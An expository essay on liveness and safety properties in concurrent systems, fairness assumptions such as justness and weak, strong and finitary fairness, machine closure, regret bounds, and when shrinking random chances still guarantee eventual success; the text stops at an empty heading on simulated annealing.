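# When Eventual Progress Can Be Guaranteed: Liveness, Fairness Assumptions and Their Limits

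## What a guarantee of eventual progress says

A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens, for example that a process waiting for a printer gets to print. A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, for example that two processes never print at the same time. Both terms come from the theory of concurrent programs, in which several processes run side by side, but similar guarantees appear in other fields. Some optimisation methods provably reach the best solution if they run for long enough, and some learning methods provably end up acting about as well as possible. Philosophers have asked whether an inquirer who keeps testing hypotheses must eventually arrive at the truth. Almost all of these guarantees depend on an assumption about the surroundings, usually that some needed opportunity keeps coming back, and when the assumption fails,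 the guarantee tends to fail too.

### Where the two terms come from

In 1967 Robert Floyd showed how to prove that a single-process program gives the right answer if it stops (partial correctness) and that it does stop (termination). Leslie Lamport wanted to do the same for programs with many processes, but few such programs are supposed to stop. He therefore generalised both properties, as he recalled in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024). The names for the generalisations came from Petri nets, a diagram language for concurrent systems, where they had rather different meanings.

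In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) described safety as the claim that something will not happen and liveness as the claim that something must. In one of the paper's examples, a producer puts messages into a buffer that holds up to *b* messages, and a consumer takes them out. The safety property is that the producer never adds to a full buffer and the consumer never takes from an empty one, so the number of waiting messages always lies between 0 and *b*. The liveness property is that the total numbers of messages sent and received both grow without limit. A program that does nothing has the safety property, which is a good reason to require liveness as well.

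### The formal definitions

These descriptions stayed informal for some years. Lamport defined safety precisely in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider did the same for liveness in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They define a run as one complete history of a system, written as an infinite sequence of states in which each state follows from the one before by a single indivisible step. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever, so the run is still infinite. A property is the set of runs that meet a requirement, and a system has the property if all its runs are in that set.

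Picture a walker who has to pass a gate. A state records where the walker stands and whether the gate is open. "The walker never bumps into the closed gate" is a safety property, and "the walker eventually passes" is a liveness property. In general, with *P* for the property:

- *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into *P*.
- *P* is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states α has some infinite continuation β such that the whole run αβ is in *P*.

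Unlike a safety violation, a liveness violation has no identifiable point at which it occurs. Someone who has watched the walker wait for a year, or even a thousand years, cannot conclude that the promise has failed, because the walker may still pass tomorrow. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) describes the contrast in terms of falsification: a finite observation can always expose a violation of a safety property, but never a violation of a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider argued that liveness could not be defined more broadly. If some finite history ruled out *P* for good, that history would be a bad thing that *P* forbids, so *P* would be at least partly a safety property.

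The definition of liveness covers all sequences of states, including those the system could never produce, and this matters for promises about the real world. Suppose somebody welds the gate shut. The definition still allows a sequence in which the gate swings open next week, so seeing the weld does not by itself refute the claim that the walker will eventually pass. But anyone who knows how welded gates behave can tell that the walker will not pass. *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 2025) makes the same point about the property that a variable *x* eventually equals 42. No finite part of a run shows the property to be false, but examining the program that produces the run often does. So a system can already be in a trap (a state or set of states that it cannot leave and in which the good outcome is impossible) even though observation alone cannot refute the liveness property.

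### Every property is a mixture of the two

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, "the walker passes the gate, and stays on the path until then" combines a safety property (not leaving the path before passing the gate) with a liveness property (eventually passing it). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, with safety properties corresponding to closed sets and liveness properties to dense sets, but there is also a short elementary proof.

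Let *P* be any property, and let *S* be the set of runs whose every finite beginning can continue into some run in *P*. Then *S* contains *P*, and *S* is a safety property because any run outside *S* has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring into *P*. Now let *L* be the set of runs that are in *P* or outside *S*. A run in both *S* and *L* must be in *P*, so the intersection of *S* and *L* is exactly *P*. *L* is a liveness property because every finite beginning can continue into a run in *L*. If it can continue into a run in *P*, that run is in *L*. If it can't, all its continuations are outside *S* and therefore in *L*.

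An example in Lamport's 2025 book illustrates the two parts. Let *P* be the property that a counter starts at 0, keeps going up by one, and eventually halts. The safety part *S* also admits the run in which the counter goes up forever, because each finite beginning of that run could still lead to a halt. The liveness part excludes that run. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) derives the theorem by starting with properties that no finite history can establish (the complements of liveness properties) and then taking complements.

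The split is useful mainly because the two parts need different proofs. To prove safety, one finds an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. To prove liveness, one typically finds a quantity that cannot decrease forever and shows that it keeps decreasing until the good thing happens.

One should not read too much into the theorem, because Alpern and Schneider also proved that, as long as there are at least two states, every property is the intersection of two *liveness* properties. Liveness properties can also contradict each other. No finite observation can rule out either "from some time on the gate stays open" or "from some time on the gate stays shut", yet no run satisfies both. A system may therefore be unable to satisfy every liveness property on a list, even if it could satisfy each one alone.

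### Deadlines

"The walker passes within ten seconds" is a safety property, even though it seems to promise progress more strongly. If the state includes a clock, then once the clock shows eleven seconds and the walker is still outside, no continuation of the run can satisfy the property. The same is true of a deadline of a billion years. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that a response within a fixed time has many of the characteristics of safety, and traced this to the rarely noticed assumption that time advances. In a run where the clock sticks at nine seconds, the walker can wait forever without missing the deadline. The classification holds as long as the clock keeps running. A promise that the walker will pass by some unspecified deadline is still a liveness property.

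Nobody can observe a liveness violation in a finite time, which raises the question of why liveness is useful. Lamport's book acknowledges that a program proven to terminate might still take more than a billion years. In practice, though, proving eventual termination is easier than proving a time limit, which is usually hard, and a program must eventually terminate to meet any time limit. Working out why a program must finish also tends to give its author a fair idea of how long it will take. This defence seems right, but it leaves the waiting time to judgement, since a liveness proof alone puts no limit on it.

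### The environment and the scheduler

A system's environment is everything that affects a run but that the system does not choose. For a program, this includes the hardware, the users and the arrival of messages. An important part of the environment is the scheduler, which decides which possible step happens next. An action is enabled in a state if the system could take it in that state. For example, the walker's step through the gate is enabled when the walker is at the gate and the gate is open.

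A process that is able to act may never get a turn. In the programs of Lamport's 1977 paper, each step begins with an arbitrary choice of one process, which could be the producer every time. In that case the buffer fills up, the producer keeps checking for room, and the consumer never moves. The safety property still holds because the buffer never overflows, but the liveness property fails. To prove liveness, Lamport had to consider only "legitimate" executions, in which every process that has not halted moves infinitely many times.

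Even a system with a single possible step needs an assumption of this sort. *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2019) uses the example of a croissant that somebody is about to eat. The system has two states, before and after eating, and one step between them. If it may stay in the first state forever, the croissant may never be eaten. The assumption that rules this out is called progress. In *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018) hold that no interesting liveness property is true without it, although many are true with progress alone.

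The stronger assumptions are called fairness assumptions, and they concern how often the scheduler gives processes a chance to act. Early multiprocess programs usually ran on machines with fewer processors than processes, often with just one processor, and some people proposed that each process should get a fair share of the processor's time. According to Lamport's book, the meaning that prevailed is much weaker and requires only that no process starve, however long it may have to wait. Weak fairness guarantees that an action is eventually taken if it stays enabled without interruption. Strong fairness guarantees this even if the action is enabled infinitely often with gaps in between.

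### The vocabulary of learning

A scheduler chooses among steps that the program's author has already written. In reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn to act from rewards, the system has to discover which steps are worth taking. The terms here follow Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2025). An agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. If the probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, the setup is a Markov decision process.

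The simplest case has a single state that never changes, so only the rewards are unknown. This is called the bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates and sees only the payout of the machine just played. A walker facing a row of levers, each of which opens the gate with some unknown probability, has the same problem. The walker can exploit what they know by pulling the lever that has worked best so far, or explore by pulling another to learn about it. Exploring usually reduces the reward in the short run.

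Regret measures that cost. After *T* steps it is the difference between the reward that a stated benchmark would have collected and the reward that the learner did collect:

regret after *T* steps = (benchmark's total reward) − (learner's total reward)

The benchmark is often the best policy for the true environment, which the learner does not know. Suppose one machine pays a dollar with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5. A gambler who sticks to the worse machine earns on average 10 cents less per play than the better machine would pay, so regret grows in proportion to the number of plays and reaches 1,000 dollars after 10,000. If regret grew only like the square root of the number of plays, it would be around 100 dollars after 10,000 plays, or a cent per play, and the regret per play would keep falling towards zero. Regret that grows more slowly than in proportion to the number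 of plays is called sublinear. Murphy reports that for Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, played in separate episodes, the best achievable worst-case regret grows like the square root of the number of steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The distinction between safety and liveness also applies to guarantees about regret. Along a single run, "the average regret goes to zero" is a liveness property, because good results later can make up for any bad start. A bound such as "the regret never exceeds ten times the square root of *T*" is a safety property, since any violation shows up at a definite step. Safety guarantees of this kind are more useful to a user with finite time.

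### Five gates

The walker's prospects depend almost entirely on how the gate behaves.

- The gate opens again and again. The walker eventually passes, provided that the scheduler does not withhold the walker's turn at every opening, though nobody can name a date.
- The gate opens at random, with a probability that shrinks at each attempt. If the attempts are independent and the probabilities shrink slowly enough, the walker passes with probability one, meaning that the runs in which the gate never opens have a total probability of zero.
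- The gate may shut for good. The promise has to become conditional (the walker passes unless the gate shuts first), or else it has to state the risk of coming too late.
- A gatekeeper watches the walker and decides after each move whether to open. Since such a gatekeeper can keep the walker out forever, a promise must either limit what the gatekeeper may do or offer something less than passage, such as low regret against a modest benchmark.
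- The gate keeps moving. What the walker has learned about its position goes out of date, so the promise can only be that the walker keeps up, and how closely depends on how far and how often the gate moves.

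## Fairness assumptions and how they secure progress

A process waiting for a resource that repeatedly becomes free will eventually get it unless the scheduler denies the process a turn every time. Computer scientists have made this qualification precise in many ways, and *Verifying Liveness Properties* (Höfner, 2017) counts about 25 versions of fairness in the literature. Each version assumes that certain runs do not occur, so a proof of liveness can ignore them. One assumption is stronger than another if it rules out at least the same runs. A stronger assumption lets one prove more but holds for fewer systems. The main ones, from weakest to strongest, are progress, justness, weak fairness and strong fairness.

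### Progress and justness

Progress guarantees only that a system that can take a step eventually takes some step. This was enough to get the croissant eaten when the model had no other step. Van Glabbeek (2019), in *Justness: A Completeness Criterion for Capturing Liveness Properties*, excludes steps that the system's environment can block from this guarantee. If the bakery may run out, the environment can block the eating of the croissant, so progress no longer guarantees that it gets eaten.

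Suppose that Cataline is about to eat her croissant in Paris while Alice, in London, makes an endless series of phone calls. A model that puts the events of both cities into a single sequence has a run consisting only of Alice's calls. That run satisfies progress because something always happens, but Cataline never eats, even though nothing stops her. Justness rules this run out. It requires that once a group of components can together take a step that the environment cannot block, at least one of them eventually takes part in some step. Here the group is Cataline alone, and her only step is to eat, so she must eventually eat.

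Justness guarantees less when a step needs two parties. Suppose Bob keeps ringing Alice, who can either answer or eat an apple. A call needs both of them, but eating an apple is also a step in which Alice takes part, so she can eat apples forever without violating justness, and Bob may never get through.

Applying justness requires knowing which component makes each step, which the usual diagrams of states and steps leave out. *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* illustrates this with two programs that have identical diagrams. Both start with *x* and *y* at 0. In the first, one process sets *x* to 1 while another adds 1 to *y* forever. The second is a single process that chooses, in every round, between adding 1 to *y* and (if *x* is still 0) setting *x* to 1. Progress is enough to ensure that *y* reaches 7 in both programs. Justness also ensures that *x* reaches 1 in the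 first program, but not in the second, where the process could choose to add 1 to *y* every time.

### Weak and strong fairness

A fairness assumption would make *x* reach 1 in both programs. The two standard forms are easiest to state in temporal logic, which adds two operators to ordinary logic. G*p* means that *p* holds now and at all later times, and F*p* means that *p* holds now or at some later time. Combining them gives GF*p*, "*p* holds infinitely often", and FG*p*, "from some time on, *p* holds without interruption". For an action *a*:

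- Weak fairness: FG enabled(*a*) ⇒ GF taken(*a*). In words: if from some time on the system could always take *a*, then it takes *a* infinitely often.
- Strong fairness: GF enabled(*a*) ⇒ GF taken(*a*). In words: if the system could take *a* infinitely often, perhaps with gaps in between, then it takes *a* infinitely often.

Strong fairness implies weak fairness, because an action that stays enabled from some time on is enabled infinitely often. If the walker's gate opens every morning and shuts every night, strong fairness guarantees that the walker eventually gets through, but weak fairness does not.

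Neither formula specifies what counts as one action. Suppose two clerks are stamping forms and the action is "somebody stamps a form". A run in which one clerk does all the stamping is strongly fair, but it violates justness because the other clerk could stamp a form at any time and never does. If each clerk's stamping is a separate action, even weak fairness rules out the run. Van Glabbeek and Höfner classify a dozen versions of fairness by this choice. Justness is weaker than weak fairness for most of these versions, but not for some, including the one that distinguishes actions by name.

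### Two processes and one critical section

The difference between weak and strong fairness matters when two processes share a resource that only one may use at a time, which is one of the most common situations in concurrent programming. The part of a program that uses the resource is called the critical section. In an example from Wahl's *Fairness and Liveness*, each process is idle (N), trying to enter its critical section (T) or inside it (C). A trying process can enter only if the other is not inside. In state T1C2, for instance, process 1 is trying and process 2 is inside. The desired liveness property is that a process that tries to enter eventually does.

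Consider the run that repeats the following three states forever.

| State | Can process 2 enter? | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| N1T2 | yes | process 1 starts trying |
| T1T2 | yes | process 1 enters |
| C1T2 | no | process 1 leaves |

Process 2 waits forever. Weak fairness permits this because it requires process 2 to enter only if, from some point on, it can always enter, and in every third state it can't. The run is not strongly fair, however, because process 2 is infinitely often able to enter, in N1T2 and again in T1T2, but never does.

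Proving the liveness property requires excluding every bad run, not just one. Suppose process 2 waits forever in some run. While waiting, it can enter the critical section from every state except C1T2. In that state only process 1 can move, so by progress it does, leading to N1T2, where process 2 can enter. Process 2 is therefore infinitely often able to enter, so by strong fairness it eventually moves. Its only move from T is into the critical section, which contradicts the assumption that it waits forever.

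Wahl uses the term absolute fairness for the requirement that every process get infinitely many turns, whatever its state, and shows that it does not guarantee progress here. The scheduler can meet this requirement by giving process 2 turns only in C1T2, when process 2 cannot use them.

Strong fairness requires a lot of overhead to implement, however. Van Glabbeek and Höfner describe a clerk who serves three windows in rotation. A customer at window 3 always arrives just after the clerk has started on window 1 and goes home just before she finishes with window 2. He is waiting each time she turns from window 1 to window 2, so she has infinitely many chances to serve him but never does. Rotation is therefore not strongly fair. A queue is strongly fair. The clerk keeps a list of the windows, always serves the first one with a customer, and then moves that window to the end. Each time she passes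 over a window with a customer, a window ahead of it moves behind it, so with *n* windows she can pass over the same one at most *n* − 1 times before serving it.

The clerk now has to remember the order of the whole list, which has *n*! possible orders. Van Glabbeek and Höfner cite a result of Fischer and Paterson that any strongly fair method for this problem needs at least *n*! memory states, while weak fairness needs only *n*. For ten windows, that is 3,628,800 states versus 10. A manager may reasonably decide that rotation is good enough and that the customer at window 3 was responsible for staying in line. For this case, van Glabbeek and Höfner propose an assumption called strong weak fairness. It protects a customer who keeps waiting, provided that the clerk is infinitely often free to serve that window, but not one who comes and goes. In the critical-section example, process 2 never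 stops trying, so this assumption would be enough.

### What a fairness assumption must leave open

An assumption added to prove a liveness property might contradict the program. Machine closure prevents this. Let *S* be the safety property that describes which steps the program may take, and let *L* be the assumption. The pair is machine closed if every finite history that satisfies *S* has an infinite continuation that satisfies both *S* and *L*. A program that follows *S* can then never reach a point where *L* has become impossible to satisfy. In *Fairness and Hyperfairness*, Lamport (2000) uses this condition to define a fairness property because he sees no other sensible definition that works for every specification language.

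*Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) gives an example of a harmless-looking assumption that fails the test. A variable *x* starts at 1, and every step that changes it multiplies it by a whole number from 2 to 7. Let *L* be the property that *x* is odd infinitely often. *L* is a liveness property because the definition of liveness allows continuations that the program could never produce. But once *x* is multiplied by 2, 4 or 6, it stays even forever. Assuming *L* therefore forbids steps that the program explicitly allows, so a reader can no longer tell from the program's rules which steps are legal.

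Any finite history the program allows can be continued into a run that satisfies weak or strong fairness, as long as the actions covered by the fairness assumption are among the program's own steps. If there are finitely many such actions, a scheduler can keep them in a list. Starting from the given history, it repeatedly runs the first action on the list that the program can take, then moves that action to the end. If the program can take none of them, the scheduler runs any other available step, or halts if there is none. The resulting run continues the given history, obeys the program's rules and is strongly fair. Lamport extends the result to infinitely many actions, provided they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

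Without some such limit, fairness can become impossible to satisfy. Van Glabbeek and Höfner give the example of a program that chooses 0 or 1 at every step, forever, where any set of possible steps may count as an action. For any given run, one such action is "make one of the choices that this run never makes". The program could take that action at every step by choosing the other digit, but in this run it never does. Every run is therefore unfair.

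Machine closure does not prevent anyone from assuming what they want to prove. If the walker can still pass after every finite history, then "the walker eventually passes" is a fairness property in Lamport's sense. Machine closure shows only that an assumption is compatible with the program, not that it is true of a real scheduler.

### Goals that fairness can secure

If a goal can become unreachable, no fairness assumption can guarantee it. Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper, in *Checking Properties within Fairness and Behavior Abstractions*, give the example of a server that manages one resource. The server answers client requests with a result if the resource is free and a rejection if it is locked. The goal is that the server returns results infinitely often, which fails in a run where the resource is locked and never freed. As long as the server can free the resource, a fairness assumption can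 exclude such runs. In a faulty version of the server, a locked resource stays locked, so no fairness assumption can restore the goal after the first lock.

Relative liveness, which Henzinger introduced in 1992, distinguishes the two servers. A property *P* is a relative liveness property of a system if every finite history of the system can be extended to an infinite run of the system that satisfies *P*. Unlike in ordinary liveness, the continuation must be one the system can produce, so "the walker eventually passes" is not a relative liveness property of a system with a welded gate.

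Relative liveness is necessary for a fairness assumption to guarantee *P*. Suppose some finite history of the system has no continuation that satisfies *P*. Machine closure requires every fairness assumption to allow this history a fair continuation. That continuation is a fair run that violates *P*.

Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper prove the converse for systems that have finitely many states and in which every infinite path through the diagram counts as a run. They also require *P* to be recognisable by a finite automaton that reads infinite sequences, which is true of every property expressible in the temporal logic above. Under these conditions, if *P* is a relative liveness property of the system, there is another finite-state system that produces exactly the same sequences of actions and whose strongly fair runs all satisfy *P*.

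The second system may need extra memory. For example, suppose a system has one state and two actions, *a* and *b*, both always possible, and the goal is for *a* to happen twice in a row. The goal is always reachable, but the run *ababab*… never meets it, even though the run is strongly fair because both actions occur infinitely often. If the system instead has two states, which record whether the last action was *a* or *b*, then "*a* after *a*" can count as a separate action. In the run *ababab*…, this action is possible infinitely often but never occurs, so strong fairness excludes the run. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a particular scheduler, even a strongly fair one, will reach every goal that stays reachable, and a designer may have to change the implementation first.

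No extra memory is needed if the goal is simply to reach one of a set of good states and strong fairness applies to each individual step in the diagram. Van Glabbeek and Höfner prove that, in a finite system, such a goal is then certain exactly when it can be reached from every state the system can get into. The main case is an infinite run. A state's distance is the number of steps on the shortest path from it to a good state. An infinite run through finitely many states visits some state infinitely often, say one at distance 5. A step from there to distance 4 is possible infinitely often, so by strong fairness the system takes it infinitely often, and therefore visits a state at distance 4 infinitely often. Repeating the argument brings the system to distance 0. Choosing each step at random, with fixed positive probabilities, achieves the same goals in a finite system with probability one.

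The argument depends on the system being finite. On an endless road, a walker who keeps walking away from the gate never stands in the same place twice. No individual step is possible infinitely often, so strong fairness places no constraint on the walker, even though the walker could always turn back.

### A wait with an unknown bound

Even strong fairness lets waits grow without limit, which Alur and Henzinger, in *Finitary Fairness*, consider needlessly permissive. In the schedule *lrllrlllrllllr*…, where *l* and *r* are turns of a left and a right process, both processes get infinitely many turns, but the right one has to wait longer each time. Finitary weak fairness excludes this schedule by requiring that each run have some number *k* such that the scheduler never postpones an enabled action more than *k* times in a row. The number may differ from run to run and need not be known.

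Their argument for the stronger assumption is that real schedulers satisfy it anyway. A scheduler with finite memory and no randomness cannot count ever longer waits, so if it is fair at all, its waits are bounded. Waits are also bounded for processes on separate processors, as long as each processor's speed stays between two fixed limits, however far apart. The argument does not cover processors whose speeds drift apart indefinitely, or a scheduler that tosses coins, since an infinite sequence of tosses contains, with probability one, runs of heads of every length.

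The bound can guarantee progress that ordinary fairness does not, as an example adapted from Alur and Henzinger shows. One process keeps switching *x* between true and false, and another keeps adding 1 to *y*. Ordinary fairness does not guarantee that, once *y* has passed 2, *x* will ever be true while *y* is not a power of two. The scheduler can have the first process set *x* to false when *y* is 2, then let it move only when *y* is 4, 8, 16 and so on, twice each time, so that *x* is false again before *y* changes. This schedule is fair in the ordinary sense because both processes get infinitely many turns. Finitary fairness rules it out because the gaps between powers of two grow. Once a gap is longer than *k*, the first process must move inside it, which makes *x* true if it was false.

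Finitary fairness also simplifies proofs of termination. The usual method is to find a whole number that decreases with every step and cannot fall below zero. Under ordinary fairness such a number may not exist, because there is no limit on how many useless steps the program may take before a useful one. The proof may then need ordinals, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers. Under finitary fairness one can add a variable that holds the unknown bound and counts down while an action waits, and the whole-number method works again. Finitary fairness also lets processes reach agreement when some of them fail, which is impossible under ordinary fairness.

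A program with finitely many states satisfies a temporal-logic formula under finitary fairness exactly when it satisfies the formula under ordinary fairness. Users also don't learn how long to wait, because finitary fairness guarantees only that some bound exists. As with deadlines, the existence of some bound is still a liveness property, whereas a known bound such as *k* = 10 would be a safety property.

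### Whether fairness may be assumed

Van Glabbeek and Höfner object that fairness assumptions are false by default. Assuming fairness amounts to believing that whoever tries something often enough will eventually succeed, and they find "nothing in our understanding of the physical universe that supports such a belief". The usual fairness assumptions imply that Bob will eventually reach Alice by phone, but she may never answer because she has broken up with him. A customer at a crowded bar with no queue may never get a beer, even though the bartender could serve them at any moment.

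Such an assumption can also hide faults in a design. A routing protocol for wireless networks should deliver every message, provided that a chain of working links joins sender and receiver and no link breaks before delivery. In a realistic model, links can appear and vanish at any time, so delivery always remains possible. *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* points out that full fairness, which assumes that a system reaches any goal that always stays reachable, then proves delivery even without those two conditions. The proof would apply equally to a network whose halves never connect. A protocol that loses messages over working links could also be proved to deliver them, as long as it always left delivery possible.

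Another limitation of weak fairness is that its guarantees can depend on how finely the model divides events. If Alice's alternative to answering Bob is a single step, she can answer at every moment in the model, and weak fairness guarantees the call. If the model splits the alternative into looking up somebody else's number and then dialling it, she cannot answer between those two steps, so weak fairness no longer guarantees the call, even though nothing about Alice has changed.

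Defenders of fairness sometimes argue that if every attempt has at least some fixed positive probability of success, endless attempts succeed with probability one. Van Glabbeek replies that the models contain no probabilities, so the chances may shrink from one attempt to the next, and that people often include a step in a model without knowing whether it could ever happen. A referee of his paper objected that a system whose surroundings will never supply some input needs a different diagram, with a state in which that input is impossible. Van Glabbeek answered that the model of a system should not depend on where the system is installed. His answer seems more practical, because the referee's approach requires the modeller to know in advance which inputs will never arrive.

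A better defence is that a guarantee which depends on fairness is still worth having. The alternating bit protocol sends messages over an unreliable channel and repeats each message until an acknowledgement arrives. If the channel may lose everything forever, no protocol can be correct, and there is no point in checking this one. If we assume that the channel does not fail forever, we can check whether the protocol ever loses a message or puts two in the wrong order through a fault in its own design. A proof that it does neither shows that the design has no flaw apart from its reliance on the channel. Van Glabbeek and Höfner accept this defence and count the protocol among the exceptional cases in which fairness is justified.

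The two sides therefore differ mainly over the default. Van Glabbeek would assume justness everywhere and add a fairness assumption for a particular choice only when the modeller can defend it. This seems right for anyone who has to rely on the result. An engineer can check against the equipment the claim that the channel does not lose every message forever, whereas a blanket fairness assumption about every choice in the model also rules out the possibility that the network never reconnects.

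### Liveness without fairness

Verifying liveness requires a fairness assumption less often than is commonly thought; Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper, for example, write that it almost always does. Assuming progress is enough to guarantee that *y* reaches 7 in the programs above, and assuming justness is enough to guarantee that Cataline eats her croissant. Textbook models often need fairness for such cases, but only because they put the steps of independent components into a single sequence and must then exclude runs in which one component never takes a step.

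Even access to a critical section need not depend on fairness. In the example with two processes, justness is not enough because process 1 keeps taking something that process 2 needs in order to enter. In Peterson's algorithm, which Höfner analyses, the program itself makes the processes take turns. A process that wants to enter announces that it is ready, gives the turn to the other process, and waits until the other is not ready or the turn comes back. If process 1 leaves and tries to enter again while process 2 is waiting, it gives the turn to process 2. Process 2 can then enter, and it stays able to enter until it does.

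Höfner reports that justness alone proves this algorithm live, provided that one process repeatedly reading a variable cannot stop another from writing to it. Otherwise, process 2 might never manage to announce that it is ready. Höfner thinks that real memory probably does not let reads block writes in this way. With more than two processes, the result depends on what happens when two of them write to the same variable at once. If one write can block the other, the algorithm is not live. If both writes go ahead and the variable ends up holding one of the two values, the algorithm is both safe and live. If simultaneous writes can leave a garbled value, it remains live, but two processes may be in the critical section at the same time.

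## Random chances that shrink, and escape from local minima

Peterson's algorithm avoids the need for a fairness assumption by making the processes take turns. Random choice can also replace the assumption. If every attempt has at least a one-in-ten chance of success, regardless of earlier outcomes, the probability that the first hundred all fail is at most 0.003 per cent, and the probability of failing forever is zero. Van Glabbeek objected that the chances may shrink from one attempt to the next. Success can still be certain if they shrink slowly enough, and there is an exact test for whether they do.

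### The divergence test

Let *p*(*t*) be the probability that attempt *t* succeeds, given that all earlier attempts failed. The probability that attempts 1 to *n* all fail is then

(1 − *p*(1)) × (1 − *p*(2)) × … × (1 − *p*(*n*)).

This product goes to zero, which makes success certain, exactly when the *p*(*t*) add up to infinity or one of them equals 1.

The first half of the proof uses the inequality 1 − *x* ≤ exp(−*x*). The product is therefore at most exp(−(*p*(1) + … + *p*(*n*))), which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. For the other half, suppose that the sum is finite and that no *p*(*t*) equals 1. From some attempt on, the chances of the remaining attempts add up to less than 1/2, so the probability that they all fail is more than 1/2. There are finitely many earlier attempts and each can fail, so the probability that they all fail is also positive. Multiplying these two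 probabilities gives a positive probability of failing forever.

Two cases, both starting at attempt 2, show the difference. If *p*(*t*) = 1/*t*, the probability of still waiting after attempt *n* is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (*n* − 1)/*n*, which cancels to 1/*n*. This tends to zero, so eventual success has probability 1. Of a thousand walkers at such gates, about ten are still waiting after attempt 100 and about one after attempt 1,000. Yet the expected wait is infinite, because computing it means adding up the probabilities of still waiting after each attempt, and 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without bound.

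If *p*(*t*) = 1/*t*², the product is (*n* + 1)/(2*n*), which falls towards 1/2, so half of the walkers never pass. A walker who has failed every attempt up to *n* has only a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of ever passing, which is 1 per cent after attempt 99. Success is still possible at every attempt, so a model that records only what is possible is the same for this gate and the previous one. The same test applies to learners that experiment less and less over time.

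### Where independence matters

The attempts need not be independent, because *p*(*t*) already takes the earlier failures into account. The better-known Borel–Cantelli lemmas use the unconditional probability of each event. By the first lemma, if the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many of the events happen, whether or not they are independent. By the second, if the sum is infinite *and the events are independent*, then with probability one infinitely many of them happen. It follows from the divergence test, because the past doesn't change the chances of independent events. One event is therefore certain to happen, and the chances after it still add up to infinity, so another is certain to follow, and so on.

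Without independence, the second lemma can fail. Suppose somebody tosses a coin once, then opens the gate every day if it lands heads and never if it lands tails. The unconditional probability that the gate opens is 1/2 every day, and these probabilities add up to infinity, but with probability 1/2 the gate never opens. The divergence test still gives the right answer because *p*(*t*) is zero after one failure.

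A walker who doesn't know what kind of gate it is faces a milder version of this. Say the gate is welded shut with probability 1/2, and otherwise opens each day with probability 1/2. Each failure makes it more likely that the gate is welded, so the walker's chance of getting through falls from 1/4 on the first day to 1/6, 1/10, 1/18 and so on. The sum of these chances is finite, and the walker fails forever with probability 1/2. The walker's ignorance alone makes the chances shrink too fast to guarantee success, which bears on van Glabbeek's other objection, that modellers often include a step without knowing whether it could ever happen.

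### When fairness and probability one coincide

Jaeger (2009), in *On fairness and randomness*, treats a probabilistic system as one implementation of a more abstract system whose choices have no probabilities, and asks which implementations are fair with probability one. Earlier work required every probability to stay above some fixed positive number. Jaeger replaces this requirement with a more general condition, divergence, which exactly characterises the fairness an implementation guarantees.

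The referee of *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* also objected to the point about shrinking chances, arguing that if the odds change after every choice, the system enters a new state each time, so its diagram should have infinitely many states. Van Glabbeek answered that a choice in a diagram may depend on something outside the modeller's grasp, perhaps an adversary who rolls "an increasingly unfair dice". The referee is right about diagrams that represent fixed probabilities, but someone has to show that a given diagram represents them.

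For a finite system with fixed probabilities, fairness and probability one are largely equivalent. Varacca and Völzer (2006), in *Temporal logics and model checking for fairly correct systems*, call a system fairly correct if it satisfies its specification under some fairness assumption. They require more of a fairness assumption than machine closure, and they define this stronger requirement with a game. Two players, Mazur and Banach, take turns extending a finite history of the system, each adding as many steps as he likes. Mazur moves first and tries to spoil the property, while Banach tries to secure it. The property counts as a fairness assumption if Banach has a winning strategy. For a gate that can always open and always shut, the property "from some time on the gate stays open" is machine closed, but Banach loses because Mazur can shut the gate at each of his turns. Banach wins if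 the property is "the gate opens infinitely often".

Their theorem applies when the system has finitely many states, a finite automaton can recognise the property, and every possible step keeps at least some fixed positive probability whatever the history. Under these conditions, the system is fairly correct exactly when the property holds with probability one. *Banach-Mazur Parity Games and Almost-sure Winning Strategies* (Oualhadj, Tible and Varacca, 2018) also credits Staiger with a separate proof.

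Brihaye and Menet (2013), in *Simple strategies for Banach-Mazur games and fairly correct systems*, explain why a property holds with probability one if Banach can win. If he can win, he can do so with replies that depend only on the current state. There are finitely many states, so the replies have a maximum length, and at every moment the chance that the system's random steps follow the right reply is at least some fixed positive number. With probability one this happens infinitely often, which produces a run that Banach could have won. Conversely, if Banach cannot win, Mazur can reach a point after which he can force the property to fail. The system reaches that point with positive probability, and by the same argument the property then fails with probability one.

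In such a system, therefore, it matters which steps are possible, but not their exact probabilities. The property "the coin eventually lands heads" fails an ordinary check because of the single run in which the coin always lands tails, but it passes a check for fair correctness. Varacca and Völzer show that, for properties written in temporal logic, checking fair correctness has the same computational complexity as ordinary checking.

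None of the conditions can be dropped. The gate that opens with probability 1/*t*² violates the fixed lower bound. An endless road violates finiteness. A walker who steps towards the gate with probability 1/3 and away from it with probability 2/3 can always still reach it, but a walker who starts one step away has only a 1/2 chance of ever doing so. For the condition on automata, Brihaye and Menet use random infinite sequences built from three digits, and the property that the sequence splits into blocks, each made of a word followed by its mirror image. Banach wins by mirroring whatever Mazur has just played. But a random sequence starts with such a block with probability at most 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2, and the rest must start with another, and so on forever, so the property has probability zero.

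### Simulated annealing

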